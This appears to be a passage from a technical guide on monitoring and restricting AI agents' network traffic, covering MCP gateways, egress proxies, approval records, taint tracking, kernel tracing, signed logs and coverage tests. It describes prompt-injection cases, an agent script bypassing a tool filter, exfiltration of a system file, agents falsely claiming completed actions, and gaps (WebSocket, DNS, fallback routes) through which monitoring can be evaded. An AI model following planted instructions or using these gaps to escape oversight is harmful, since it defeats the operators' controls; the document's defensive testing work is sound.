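Suppose the agent calls a tool to read a bug report. Its MCP client connects to the gateway through Squid, so the gateway's hostname must be on the allowlist, and Squid logs the connection. The gateway checks that the workflow permits the tool, logs the call and passes it to the GitHub tool server. According to GitHub's draft *MCP Gateway Specification*, the gateway gives clients access over HTTP to several kinds of tool server. Some of these use stdio, so a network proxy would otherwise miss their messages.

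The gateway can also remove text from untrusted users before it reaches the model. In public repositories, it keeps only content from owners, members and collaborators by default. This blocks many planted instructions, but it also hides ordinary users' bug reports from the model until a trusted reviewer approves them.

The tool server then makes its own request to GitHub. According to the documentation, Squid enforces a separate domain allowlist for each custom tool server, but the network diagram places the gateway and the GitHub tool server outside the network that contains Squid and the agent. An operator should check that a tool server's requests go through Squid.

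Page fetches and scripts' web requests bypass the gateway, but the firewall sends both to the Squid proxy, which forwards or refuses them based on their domain. GitHub's *Agentic Workflow Firewall* lists a Squid log of web requests and the decision on each, and a kernel log of blocked traffic and protocols other than HTTP. With optional TLS interception, Squid can also check URL paths. The gateway's trust filter doesn't cover fetched pages, so instructions planted on a permitted site can still reach the model.

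To call the model, the agent's software sends the conversation to the API proxy, which adds the key and forwards the request. The proxy logs details about each request and response.

### Changes wait until the agent exits

GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026), a working draft, describes how an agent can add a comment without being able to change anything on GitHub while it runs. The agent calls a tool that checks the format of the request and writes it to a file. After the agent exits, the automation service passes the file to later jobs. A second model looks for leaked secrets and malicious code. If it finds none, a job with write permission cleans the text, enforces the workflow's limits and posts the comment.

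The last job can compare the agent's request with what the job is about to send. By default, it takes the bug report's number from the event that started the workflow, so a misled agent can't redirect the comment to another report. It uses a number supplied by the agent only if the workflow's author has permitted any target. If the number it is about to use differs from the authorized one, the job stops.

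The shop could handle refunds this way. The support agent would file a request and tell the customer that the refund is pending, and a separate program would pay it after the checks. This works less well when the agent's next step depends on the result. GitHub gives unposted bug reports temporary identifiers so that an agent can refer to them, but the support agent can't tell a customer that her bank has accepted a refund before it has been sent.

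### Limits that GitHub acknowledges

GitHub excludes covert channels from its threat model. A covert channel carries information through something not meant to carry it, such as the timing of requests to a permitted site. Each request would look normal in Squid's log.

GitHub also warns against relying on the API proxy to authenticate code already running in the agent container. The proxy keeps the model key secret, but a script in that container may be able to send its own requests through the proxy. The company would pay for them, and an entry in the proxy's log doesn't prove that the agent's own software sent the request.

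The safe outputs specification acknowledges that an agent may write plausible but inappropriate content that stays within the limits. The model that reviews the stored changes might catch this, but it uses the same AI engine as the agent and reads text that an attacker may have influenced. Its verdict can only block or allow the later jobs, so an attacker who fooled it would still be bound by the fixed limits.

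### Matching a call with its requests

An investigator with separate gateway and proxy logs has to match their entries. A shared identifier, such as the MCP trace identifier described earlier, makes this easy. The shop's filter could label a refund call `c-7f3a`, and the refund server would copy the label into a header of its request to the payment company. The proxy would log the label and could remove the header before forwarding the request.

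Anyone who has seen the label, including the agent, can copy it. So the proxy can use it to find the matching call, but shouldn't accept it as proof of approval.

Scripts and command-line programs don't normally carry such a label. *Agent-Warden* (2026) notes that their actions may be missing from the agent's own trace, and describes kernel records as a complement. Two research systems collect such records with eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small monitoring programs inside the kernel. Both systems also read the agent's exchanges with its model at the point where the TLS library encrypts or decrypts them, so they don't need an extra certificate.

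The earlier system, *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), combines three clues. The first is the process tree, which shows, for example, that the agent started a shell and the shell started Python. The second is timing, which shows whether an action followed a model reply within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds. The third is matching text, such as a web address that appears in both the reply and a later action.

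In one test, a hidden instruction led a coding agent to send a system file to a collection server. AgentSight reduced 521 recorded events to 37, and a second model identified the attack from those 37. Monitoring increased the running time of three ordinary tasks by an average of 2.9%.

Timing is a weak clue when work is slow or parallel. A script might spend a minute reading orders before it connects, and two commands running at once might both fit the window. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder case, in which the agent schedules a script to run later. The operating system starts the script after the agent has exited, so neither the time nor the process tree links it to the agent.

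AgentLoupe gives each independent prompt a label in the kernel. Programs that the agent starts inherit the label, as do the files they write and any program that later opens or runs one of those files. If the shop's agent scheduled its refund script for midnight, the script's connection to the payment company would still carry the label of the conversation in which the agent wrote it.

Labels can spread too far, because many harmless programs may open the same file. AgentLoupe limits this by starting a new label for each independent prompt and recording a link to the old one. AgentLoupe added 4.5% to 8.0% to the running time of three tasks. Bao and colleagues demonstrated the tracing in only two attack scenarios and haven't measured how often it links unrelated events or misses related ones, though they call it reliable. The labels exist only on one machine, so they don't follow a call to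 a remote tool server.

The best method therefore depends on how the request left:

| Source of the request | How to match it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The shop's own tool server | Call identifier copied into the request | The server has to copy it |
| A shell command | Process tree, session and time | Parallel commands are hard to separate |
| A scheduled script | Kernel label on the file | Error rates are unknown |
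| Another company's tool server | No match possible on the shop's network | The request starts elsewhere |

One tool call can cause many requests, so the log should store a call identifier with every request. Requests from several calls can also share a connection, for example when a refund server sends several customers' refunds over one open connection to the payment company. The proxy then has to match each request within the connection to its call, which it can do only if it decrypts the traffic.

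### Alerts from the combined log

The first useful alert is for a request with no matching tool call. If the payment company receives a refund request and the MCP log has no refund call, something has bypassed the filter. The shop shouldn't apply this alert to every request, because agents also generate background traffic. In the Copilot run described earlier, most connections had no MCP messages, and all of those were legitimate. The shop should count built-in tool calls as possible matches and exempt known background traffic by program and destination.

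Another alert is triggered when a tool server contacts an unexpected host. The refund server needs to reach only the payment company, so a connection to any other host suggests a flaw or a break-in. The proxy can block the connection without reading the tool call. The shop can then check the call's record to see which arguments the server was processing, which helps it find the cause.

The third pattern is a private read followed by an external write. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes a coding assistant that reads a bug report in a public repository. The report contains instructions to copy information from a private repository into a public comment. The assistant's user has permission to read the private repository and post the comment, so checking each call's permissions would allow both. Microsoft's policy blocks the comment because the assistant has already read both untrusted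 text and private data.

The combined log extends this alert to writes that don't use MCP. If the support agent reads a customer's order through a tool and then posts to a forum with `curl`, the tool-call record shows the read and the proxy log shows the post. But this sequence doesn't prove that the post contains private data. The agent also reads an address before legitimately booking a courier, so the alert needs a list of approved recipients for each kind of data.

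### Both $500 refunds under a joint policy

When a manager approves the refund, the shop's filter can write a record that the proxy can read and the agent can't change:

```json
{
  "call_id": "c-7f3a",
  "caller": "support-agent",
  "tool": "create_refund",
  "order_id": "A-1042",
  "amount_usd": 500,
  "approved_by": "manager-12",
  "expires": "2026-10-07T14:35:00Z",
  "used": false
}
```

The filter writes a similar record, without a manager's name, when it allows a refund of $50 or less. The proxy accepts a POST to `/v1/refunds` only from the refund server's container, and only if an unused, unexpired record has the same order and amount. It marks the record as used before forwarding the request, so two simultaneous requests can't share one approval.

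In the first version of the refund, the agent calls `create_refund` and the filter holds the call until the manager approves it. The refund server then sends the POST, and the proxy finds the record, adds the payment key and forwards the request. In the second version, the agent's script sends the same POST from the agent's container, and the proxy refuses it and alerts the shop. The table includes three less obvious cases.

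| Request that reaches the proxy | Sent from | Approval record | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500, after an approved call | Refund server | Matches | Forward |
| $500, from the script | Agent's container | None | Refuse and alert |
| $500, from the script, copying an approved call | Agent's container | Matches | Refuse and alert |
| $5,000, after approval for $500 | Refund server | Wrong amount | Refuse and alert |
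| $500, sent a second time | Refund server | Already used | Refuse |

The last rule would also block a legitimate retry after the payment company's reply got lost. Some payment services accept an idempotency key, a value that marks a request as a repeat of an earlier one. The proxy could allow a retry with the same key, order and amount, because the payment company wouldn't pay it twice. The proxy also needs a rule for converting the amount if the payment company expects it in cents.

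If the proxy can't reach the approval records, it should refuse refunds but can still allow lookups at the courier's site. The joint policy can't correct a bad approval, so a customer who lies convincingly to a manager about a broken kettle may still get a refund.

### Tracking where data came from

The approval record works because a refund has an order number and an amount to compare. A forum post has no such fields, and its text may look harmless even when a planted instruction led the agent to write it. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) concludes that unsafe behaviour "can arise from influence, not content alone". Taint tracking addresses this by marking data from an untrusted or private source and carrying the mark to anything derived from it. Information-flow control uses those marks to decide which actions to allow.

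*CaMeLoT* (2026) describes CaMeL, a 2025 research system in which one model receives the user's trusted request and writes a plan as a restricted Python program, and a separate part of the system processes untrusted content. An interpreter runs the plan and records where each value came from and who may read it. A policy uses these records to allow or deny each tool call before it runs.

The plan alone doesn't make the agent safe. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) explains that untrusted data can't add steps to the plan but can affect which of its existing branches runs. It can also change a value inside a permitted step. For instance, a planted instruction might change the recipient of a message already in the plan, and CaMeL needs its data policies to stop that. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports holes in CaMeL's defences, though the paper's own agent implements only some of CaMeL's policies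 and its tests cover only banking tasks.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, which lets the agent plan as it goes. When a tool returns untrusted text, FIDES stores the text in a variable and gives the planning model only the variable's name. That model can pass the variable to another tool or have an isolated model answer a question about the text.

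For the kettle question, the isolated model would read the forum page and return only yes or no, so a planted instruction couldn't reach the planner as text. The planner can also read the whole page, but FIDES then marks the conversation as untrusted and restricts later actions.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes the two main policies. One permits an action with consequences only if the model chose it in a trusted context. The other permits the agent to send data only to recipients who may already read it. When the agent combines two documents, only people who may read both may read the result. For example, if Ann and Bob may read one document, and Bob and Carol may read the other, only Bob may read a summary of both.

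FIDES assumes that whoever instructs the agent is trusted, but the shop's agent takes instructions from customers. If the shop marked their messages as untrusted, the first policy would require a manager for every refund request. The shop could relax the policy by keeping the $50 limit and letting the isolated model extract only an order number and a yes-or-no answer to whether the customer wants a refund.

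### What the tracking costs

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks, using the older GPT-4o model. They counted 152 attacks that succeeded without any defence, 21 with FIDES but its policy checks off, and none with the checks on. The benchmark's automatic scoring counted three successes with the checks on, but the researchers reviewed and rejected them. They also don't count attacks that only alter text without changing the agent's actions or leaking private data, so a misleading summary could still get through.

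The table gives the percentage of ordinary tasks each planner completed when nobody attacked it. The variable-passing planner stores tool results in variables but never reads them.

| Planner | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Basic, with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| Variable passing, with checks | 48.0 | 44.0 | 56.3 | 35.2 |
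| FIDES, no checks | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 |

Adding checks to the basic planner cut its success on banking tasks by more than half, because the first untrusted text it read restricted everything it did afterwards. With checks on, FIDES completed 8% more tasks on average than the basic planner, and 16% more with OpenAI's o1 model, which suggests that the checks reduce task completion less when the model is stronger.

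The paper also reports that FIDES's added mechanisms reduce performance by only 6.3% when its checks are off. The GPT-4o figures in the table don't support this, since their unweighted average across the four groups falls by about 24 percentage points. The 6.3% may refer to a different model.

Kolluri and colleagues report that such defences lower task success on AgentDojo by up to 30%. They argue that the usual comparison is unfair because it counts a blocked action as a failure for the protected agent but lets the unprotected agent act without approval, when most companies would require a person to approve its risky actions. When they counted approvals instead, basic information-flow control reduced the number needed by a factor of up to 1.5 without lowering task success. Their own agent, Prudentia, plans around the policies and needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals than FIDES, which several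 of them also worked on.

Prudentia can also have the user approve a piece of text instead of each action based on it. If an email lists ten jobs, the user approves the email once instead of ten separate actions. This saves effort but makes the one decision more important, because an instruction hidden in the email would also count as trusted.

CaMeL also costs more to run. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that, for the median AgentDojo task, CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent. Providers usually charge by the token, which is a piece of text. The paper proposes a competing defence, but its token counts are simple for others to repeat.

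### Labels in working products

In *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), Microsoft announced in May that FIDES was available in its Agent Framework. Microsoft has also built prototypes that carry labels in MCP's general metadata field, `_meta`. Programs that don't support the labels can ignore them. GitHub's tool server can mark content from public repositories as public and untrusted, and content from private ones as private and trusted. Copilot's command-line agent has an experimental setting that enforces policies based on these labels, but only for selected tools from that server.

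For other tool servers, Microsoft offers a gateway that adds the labels. To use it, someone has to define the structure of each tool's results, write a function that carries labels from arguments to results, and choose a policy. An easier option is to use MCP's existing tool annotations, such as whether a tool only reads data. A dishonest server could annotate its tools falsely, so this suits only trusted servers.

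These labels normally exist only inside the agent's software. The policy can block a shell command before it runs, but once a script starts, the script can read an order from a file and send it out unlabeled. The proxy's destination rules still apply to that script. Combining the policy with the proxy would let the shop use labels for tool calls and a short allowlist for everything else.

### One program or several

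Pipelock scans web requests, WebSocket messages and MCP calls in one program. Guan describes agentgateway as routing MCP, model, API and agent-to-agent traffic. With one program, the shop can use a single policy file and log, and doesn't have to pass the refund's approval between components. This works only if the refund server's outgoing request passes through that program as well as the agent's call.

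If one program enforces both MCP and REST rules, a fault like agentgateway's earlier one with oversized request bodies could weaken both at the same time. Guan adds that each new protocol version and service creates more paths through a gateway's controls. A shared program may also concentrate keys in one place, as OneCLI's proxy does.

GitHub's separate containers limit some of this damage, but they aren't fully independent. The MCP gateway starts tool servers through the Docker socket, which controls the machine's containers. An attacker who took over the gateway could probably use the socket to interfere with the firewall too. GitHub treats the firewall, the API proxy and the gateway as privileged, and warns that a failure at this level may defeat the protections above it.

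A sensible arrangement for the shop is to write the rules in one place and run the filter and the proxy as separate programs under separate accounts. The filter needs permission to write approvals, and the proxy to read them and mark them as used. Neither needs the other's keys. This takes more work to maintain, and the shop has to test both programs whenever the refund format changes.

### Records signed outside the agent

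An agent with a shell may be able to edit a log stored on its own machine. A proxy can make such edits detectable by signing each record with a key the agent can't read. *Epistemic Guard* (Maxwell, 2026) describes a proxy that does this for MCP calls. It starts each tool server, removes the signing key from the server's environment and links every record to the one before it. In tests, the software rejected all 200 records that Maxwell had altered.

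The records also show whether the server rejected a call before running it or the call failed partway. If the refund server crashes during a call, the payment may already have gone through, so the shop should check with the payment company before trying again.

A valid signature shows that the key's holder signed the record and that nobody has changed it since. It doesn't show that the contents are true, that a manager authorized the action, or that the log is complete. Maxwell acknowledges that a tool server can falsely report success, in which case the proxy signs an accurate copy of a false reply. Maxwell's proxy covers every action only if the agent has no other route, such as a shell or a built-in web tool, and the current version handles only local tool servers that use stdio.

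As with Pipelock, whoever controls the signing key can sign false records. Someone who can delete the end of the log may also be able to hide the latest entries, because the remaining records still link correctly. The shop can guard against this by regularly sending the latest record's fingerprint to a separate system.

Maxwell's software also compares the agent's written answers with the signed records, to catch an agent that claims to have done something it hasn't. In 60 live test conversations, it caught 25 of 26 unsupported claims but also flagged 13 of 34 acceptable answers. With that many false alarms, it's better suited to asking the agent to check its answer than to blocking the answer.

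The egress log is a separate check on the tool server. If a signed record lists a refund paid by the server but the proxy logged no matching request to the payment company, either the server's report is false or its request bypassed the proxy.

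## Testing whether the coverage is complete

The joint refund policy works only if every request passes through the filter or the proxy. Configuration files show only the intended routing, so the shop has to send test traffic to check that requests follow it.

Some products sold as checks don't test whether coverage is complete. LatticeFlow's *Egress Control (Claude Managed Agent)* confirms that an environment's settings restrict outbound traffic to an allowlist, but states that it doesn't verify that the restriction is enforced. AI Agent Assembly, a policy tool for agents, lets an operator replay recorded requests against a new allowlist. Replaying them can catch a badly written rule, but not a program whose traffic never reaches the rules.

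### Testing each path

The tester sends a harmless marked value from every program to receivers the shop owns:

1. List every program that can open a connection and every protocol it can use. Include tool servers, scheduled jobs and set-up scripts, and compare the list with a few days of operating-system records.
2. Set up two receivers, one on the allowlist and one not. For DNS, the receiver is a name server for a domain the shop owns.
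3. Make up a customer's address, add a different label for each path, and give the proxy a rule that detects it.
4. Send the value from each program over each protocol. Start from inside the agent's own environment, because a terminal that the tester opens may run under another account with different restrictions.
5. Record four results. "Routed" means the proxy received the request. "Read" means it found the value on its way to the listed receiver. "Blocked" means nothing reached the unlisted receiver. "Logged" means a record reached the place where staff would look.

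Here are invented results for the shop:

| Program | Protocol | Routed | Read | Blocked | Logged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's shell | HTTPS | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent's shell | WebSocket | Yes | No | Yes | Opening request only |
| Agent's shell | HTTP/3 | No | No | Yes | Yes, by the firewall |
| Agent's shell | DNS lookup | No | No | No | No |
| Web-fetch tool | HTTPS | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
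| Refund server | HTTPS | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stock-lookup server, started by hand | HTTPS | No | No | No | No |
| Set-up script | HTTPS | No | No | No | No |

HTTP/3 traffic skips the proxy, but the firewall stops it, so that path is safe. The WebSocket path is open to any site on the allowlist, because the proxy can't read the messages. The shop should refuse WebSocket connections or use a proxy that can read their messages. DNS lookups need a resolver that refuses unlisted names. The stock-lookup server and the set-up script should run in containers with no route out except the proxy.

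For the last column, *Egress Control for AI Agents* recommends logging a request's size and hash (a short fingerprint computed from the data) instead of its body. The tester can compute the hash of each test request and look for it in the log, so the log doesn't need to contain customers' data.

An entry in the proxy's log is no use if nobody receives the alert. GitLab's security team runs scripted attacks in a test environment every week and checks that each alert gets from the original log to the team's dashboards (GitLab, 2026). The team decided against inserting fake log entries because they would skip the transfer from the source to the monitoring system, and that transfer often fails.

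After the test, the shop can leave a fake key, called a "canary token", in the agent's environment. No legitimate program uses the key, so if it appears in outbound traffic, something is sending out the environment's secrets. Pipelock has a command that generates such a token, according to its description on Glama.

### GitLab's Sandbox Probe

GitLab has published a working probe of this kind for the sandbox around its automated agent jobs. When a user mentions the probe in an issue, the agent runs two fixed scripts and posts their output as comments. The agent doesn't choose the checks or interpret the results, so a failure can't be reported as a pass because a model summarized it wrongly.

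The first line of the report shows whether the sandbox is active. It counts as active only if its settings are in place and it has blocked an attempt to write outside the permitted directories. The default software image runs as root, which could normally write there, so a refused write is evidence that the sandbox blocked it.

The probe makes 14 checks of the configuration, the file system and the network. For the network checks, it contacts each of five domains in three ways, two over HTTPS and one over plain HTTP. GitLab ran the probe in "flexible" mode, which lets a project add domains to the group's allowlist, and in "strict" mode, which doesn't.

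| Domain | Flexible | Strict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| `gitlab.com` | Allowed | Allowed | Always permitted |
| `registry.npmjs.org` | Allowed | Allowed | On the recommended list |
| `pypi.org` | Blocked | Blocked | On the project's list of blocked domains |
| `example.com` | Allowed | Blocked | On the project's allowlist |
| `httpbin.org` | Blocked | Blocked | On no list |

All 14 checks gave the expected result in both modes. In the `pypi.org` row, the block took priority even though the domain is also on the recommended list, which an administrator could easily get wrong. The proxy returns `blocked-by-allowlist` for every refusal, so an administrator has to look at the configuration checks to find the rule responsible.

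The probe contacts the domains through the proxy, so it doesn't test whether a program that ignores the proxy can connect directly. GitLab acknowledges that traffic to the machine itself and to private network addresses doesn't pass through the proxy and isn't part of the test. An internal tool server could be at one of those addresses. The published runs used a project with no custom image or set-up script, the two settings that can take a job outside the sandbox's protection.

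The probe doesn't try WebSockets either, and this sandbox has already had a problem with them. GitLab's incident report *2026-06-03* (2026) explains that some agent jobs couldn't start because the sandbox's proxy doesn't support requests to switch to WebSocket. A change to the default configuration had left GitLab's own hosts without an exemption from the proxy, so GitLab reverted it. The connection failed closed, so it didn't bypass inspection, but the jobs couldn't run. With an exemption they can run, but the proxy can't check their traffic, so a tester should list every exemption as a separate path.

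An operator can add domains to the probe and mark each as expected to pass or be blocked. The shop could add its two receivers, then write its own checks for direct connections, WebSockets and DNS.

### With the proxy stopped

Next, the tester stops the proxy and sends every marked value again. Nothing should reach either receiver. If a value arrives, the program has another route out. It may have used that route all along, or it may connect directly only when the proxy doesn't answer, a fallback the ordinary test wouldn't reveal.

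A computer outside the restricted network should send a value to the same receiver at the same time. If that value doesn't arrive either, the receiver may be down, so a clean result doesn't show that the restricted network blocked the traffic.

The tester should also stop the other parts one at a time, including the content scanner, the DNS filter and the store of refund approvals. A missing sandbox needs its own test because GitLab's jobs still run by default when the sandbox can't start, and GitLab warns that a flow can run normally while unprotected.

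Pipelock has a comparable option for containers that don't let it create a separate network. With that option, the agent starts anyway, but direct connections may bypass the proxy, according to Glama. The shop therefore has to test in the same kind of container it uses for real work.

A running proxy can also fail to interpret a request. Cloudflare's *Package registry security* documents a check that recognises software downloads by the form of the web address. The check treats any request it can't classify as ordinary traffic and lets it through, so that an error never breaks an installation. This is reasonable for a company that mainly wants its developers to keep working, but it means that a rule blocking a harmful package won't stop a download whose address the check doesn't recognise. The tester should send the listed receiver a body that is too large, a compressed one and one in an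 unfamiliar format, and see which of them the proxy forwards without inspecting.

### Coverage as a ratio

A single percentage is useful for tracking changes over time:

Coverage = outbound requests the filter saw ÷ all outbound requests at the network boundary

For an MCP filter, the shop can count a request as seen if the filter read the tool call that caused it. This is generous, because the filter reads the call and not the request itself. Suppose the shop's agents send 1,000 requests in a day:

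| Source | Requests | Seen by the MCP filter |
|---|---|---|
| Tool servers, after a tool call | 120 | Yes |
| Software package downloads | 700 | No |
| Calls to the model provider | 150 | No |
| Pages from the courier's site | 29 | No |
| A script's upload to an unknown site | 1 | No |

The filter's coverage is 120 ÷ 1,000, or 12%. If the shop downloaded its packages in advance, the day's total would fall to 300 requests and coverage would rise to 40%. But the filter would still cover the same calls and miss the upload.

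The 700 downloads may contain nothing private, while the upload may contain the whole customer database. A filter that inspected 999 of the 1,000 requests would have 99.9% coverage and could still miss that upload. So the shop should also keep a list of the paths nobody inspects, ranked by what data each program can read and who could receive it.

A filter with high coverage can still make the wrong decision. For example, a proxy could see every request and forward one that exploits a flaw in a permitted service, like the package service in OpenAI's July test.

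The total has to come from somewhere other than the proxy. If the shop used the proxy's own log for both numbers, coverage would always be 100%, because a request that bypassed the proxy would be missing from both. A firewall or router can supply the total, but without decryption it counts connections instead of requests, so a WebSocket that carries 50 refund messages would count once. Requests that another company's tool server sends never cross the shop's boundary, so they don't appear in the total.

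### How much a clean test proves

A firewall rule normally produces the same result each time, so a tester learns more by trying another path than by repeating the same one. Testing whether a model leaks data takes many runs because the model's behaviour varies.

Suppose a defence really leaks in a fraction *p* of runs, and the runs are independent. The chance of seeing no leak in *n* runs is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

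To find the highest leak rate that is still compatible with a clean test at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5% and solve for *p*:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

A defence that leaks about 9.5% of the time would still pass 30 runs in a row about once in 20 attempts. Lan and colleagues tested each of their defences 30 times, so a clean result from one of their content filters is compatible with a leak in almost one run out of ten.

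| Runs without a leak | Highest leak rate still compatible |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Dividing 3 by the number of clean runs gives nearly the same figures. The shop needs 299 clean runs to rule out a leak rate of 1% or more. If one run leaks, the shop needs 473 runs in total to support the same claim.

The calculation applies only to the attack tested. Rahman and Kim found that paraphrases of one attack succeeded from 0% to 100% of the time, so 299 clean runs with one wording are weak evidence that another wording will fail. Repeating a run with the same page and settings may also produce nearly the same output. Those runs aren't independent, so the attack's true success rate could be higher than the table shows.

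### How many alerts are real

Suppose the shop's proxy scans 200,000 requests a day, two of which are real leaks. The scanner detects 90% of leaks and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of harmless requests, or about 200 a day.

- Real leaks detected: 2 × 0.9 = 1.8
- False alarms: 199,998 × 0.001 ≈ 200
- All alerts: about 202

Staff have to read about 112 alerts to find each real leak, and the scanner still misses one leak every five days on average. If the proxy blocks every request the scanner flags, it also stops 200 legitimate requests a day.

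Some detectors have a higher false-alarm rate than this. Constellation Network, a vendor, set the threshold of its prompt-injection detector to allow false alarms on up to 1% of harmless inputs. At that limit, the shop would get about 2,000 false alarms a day.

A better scanner would help, and so would scanning fewer requests. Suppose 2,000 of the day's requests carry free text to permitted sites, and both leaks are among them. If the shop scans only those, it can expect about two false alarms and 1.8 real ones, so nearly half of its alerts are real. It has to rely on the allowlist and narrow rules for the other requests.

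The shop should measure the false-alarm rate on its own traffic. It would need 2,995 harmless requests without an alarm to show that the rate is below 0.1%, by the formula for clean runs.

### Public test sets

Waldrep, who develops Pipelock, wrote *agent-egress-bench*, a public set of test cases for tools that inspect agents' traffic. Waldrep's *We built a test corpus for AI agent egress security tools* describes a first version with 56 attacks and 16 harmless cases. The cases cover secrets in web addresses, bodies and headers, instructions planted in replies, and misuse of MCP tools. Each case is a file with the content to send, the correct decision and the reason for it. A runner program feeds each case to the product and records whether the product blocks it.

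The set has since grown to 151 cases, 37 of them harmless, and now includes WebSocket messages and secrets under several layers of encoding. Waldrep, in *I published my benchmark scores. Your turn*, gives these results for Pipelock 2.1.2:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Attacks blocked, applicable cases only | 96.2% |
| Attacks blocked, full set | 89.4% |
| Harmless cases blocked | 0% |

Waldrep publishes the failures. Pipelock missed half of the attacks in request bodies because its scanner removed only one layer of encoding. However, Waldrep explains five missed attacks, and five misses out of at most 114 attacks would mean Pipelock caught 95.6% or less. The reported 96.2% fits four misses, so one of the published numbers seems to be off by one.

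The 0% false-alarm rate is weak evidence because it comes from only 37 harmless cases. The true rate could still be about 7.8%, which would mean about 15,600 false alarms a day for the shop.

The benchmark scores cases that a product doesn't support as "not applicable" instead of failed. In the first version, 24 of the 72 cases concerned MCP. A filter that reads only MCP could block every attack it faced and report 100%, even though it was never tested on the other 48 cases. Buyers should therefore ask for the percentage across the full set of cases.

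The results aren't independent, because Waldrep wrote both the cases and the product and can fix the product until it passes. When he published the scores, nobody else had submitted any. The set would be more useful if other vendors ran it, which they can, but a product tuned to public cases may still miss new ones. The scores are also for an old version. According to Pipelock's description on Glama, new versions are tested on a schedule, but their scores aren't published automatically.

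Other test sets have a wider scope. Agentomy's *VIGIL* has 148 scenarios in 14 categories and comes from a company that sells controls for agents. *AgentShield Benchmark* has 537 cases, 205 of them on prompt injection, and combines the results into an overall score. It subtracts points for false alarms by this formula, where FPR is the fraction of legitimate requests that a product blocks:

Penalty = FPR^1.3 × 40

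A product that blocks half of all legitimate requests loses about 16 points. One that blocks 0.1% loses only about 0.005 points, but it would still give the shop 200 false alarms a day. A buyer with a lot of traffic should therefore compare false-alarm rates directly.

A perfect score on *agent-egress-bench* would show that a product makes good decisions about the requests it receives. The benchmark's runner delivers the test cases to the product, so only the path-by-path test can show whether the shop's own traffic reaches it.

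### How much inspection slows an agent

Few speed figures have been published for egress inspection. Pipelock's description on Glama reports that version 3.7.0 handled 333 requests a second on a six-core processor while writing signed records, and lost none of the records for a million requests. The developer warns that this isn't a guarantee of capacity. The shop's 200,000 requests a day average 2.3 a second, so even a busy hour should stay well below 333 a second.

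But a proxy can handle many requests at once and still delay each of them. *AgentShield Benchmark* scores products on their 95th-percentile response time, giving 100 points if it is under 50 milliseconds and 5 if it is over a second. The shop could send the same requests with and without the proxy and compare the typical and slowest times. It should turn on decryption and body scanning first and include some large uploads, because a test with the default settings might measure little more than forwarding.

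### Guidance from OWASP and NIST

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software risks, has a Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which names kinds of threat such as "Agent Goal Hijack" and "Tool Misuse". In *AASTF*, anonymousAAK dates the list to December 2025 and bases an open-source testing framework on it.

Vendors use these categories to describe their products, but the labels are imprecise. Waldrep classifies the leaks through web addresses, bodies, headers and MCP arguments as Tool Misuse, which accounts for 42 of his first 72 cases. In a table on Glama, Pipelock's vendor rates the product's coverage of Tool Misuse as only "partial" and its coverage of "Rogue Agents" as "strong". A buyer who reads that a product "covers the OWASP Top 10" should ask which programs and protocols were tested.

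In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started an initiative on security standards for agents through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation. GitLab (2026), which sells to government agencies, calls it the first federal program of its kind and says it gives agencies a reference for how to authenticate, authorize and log agents. Those measures would help the shop trace a refund to the agent that requested it, but a company could adopt all of them and still have a set-up script that connects directly to the internet.
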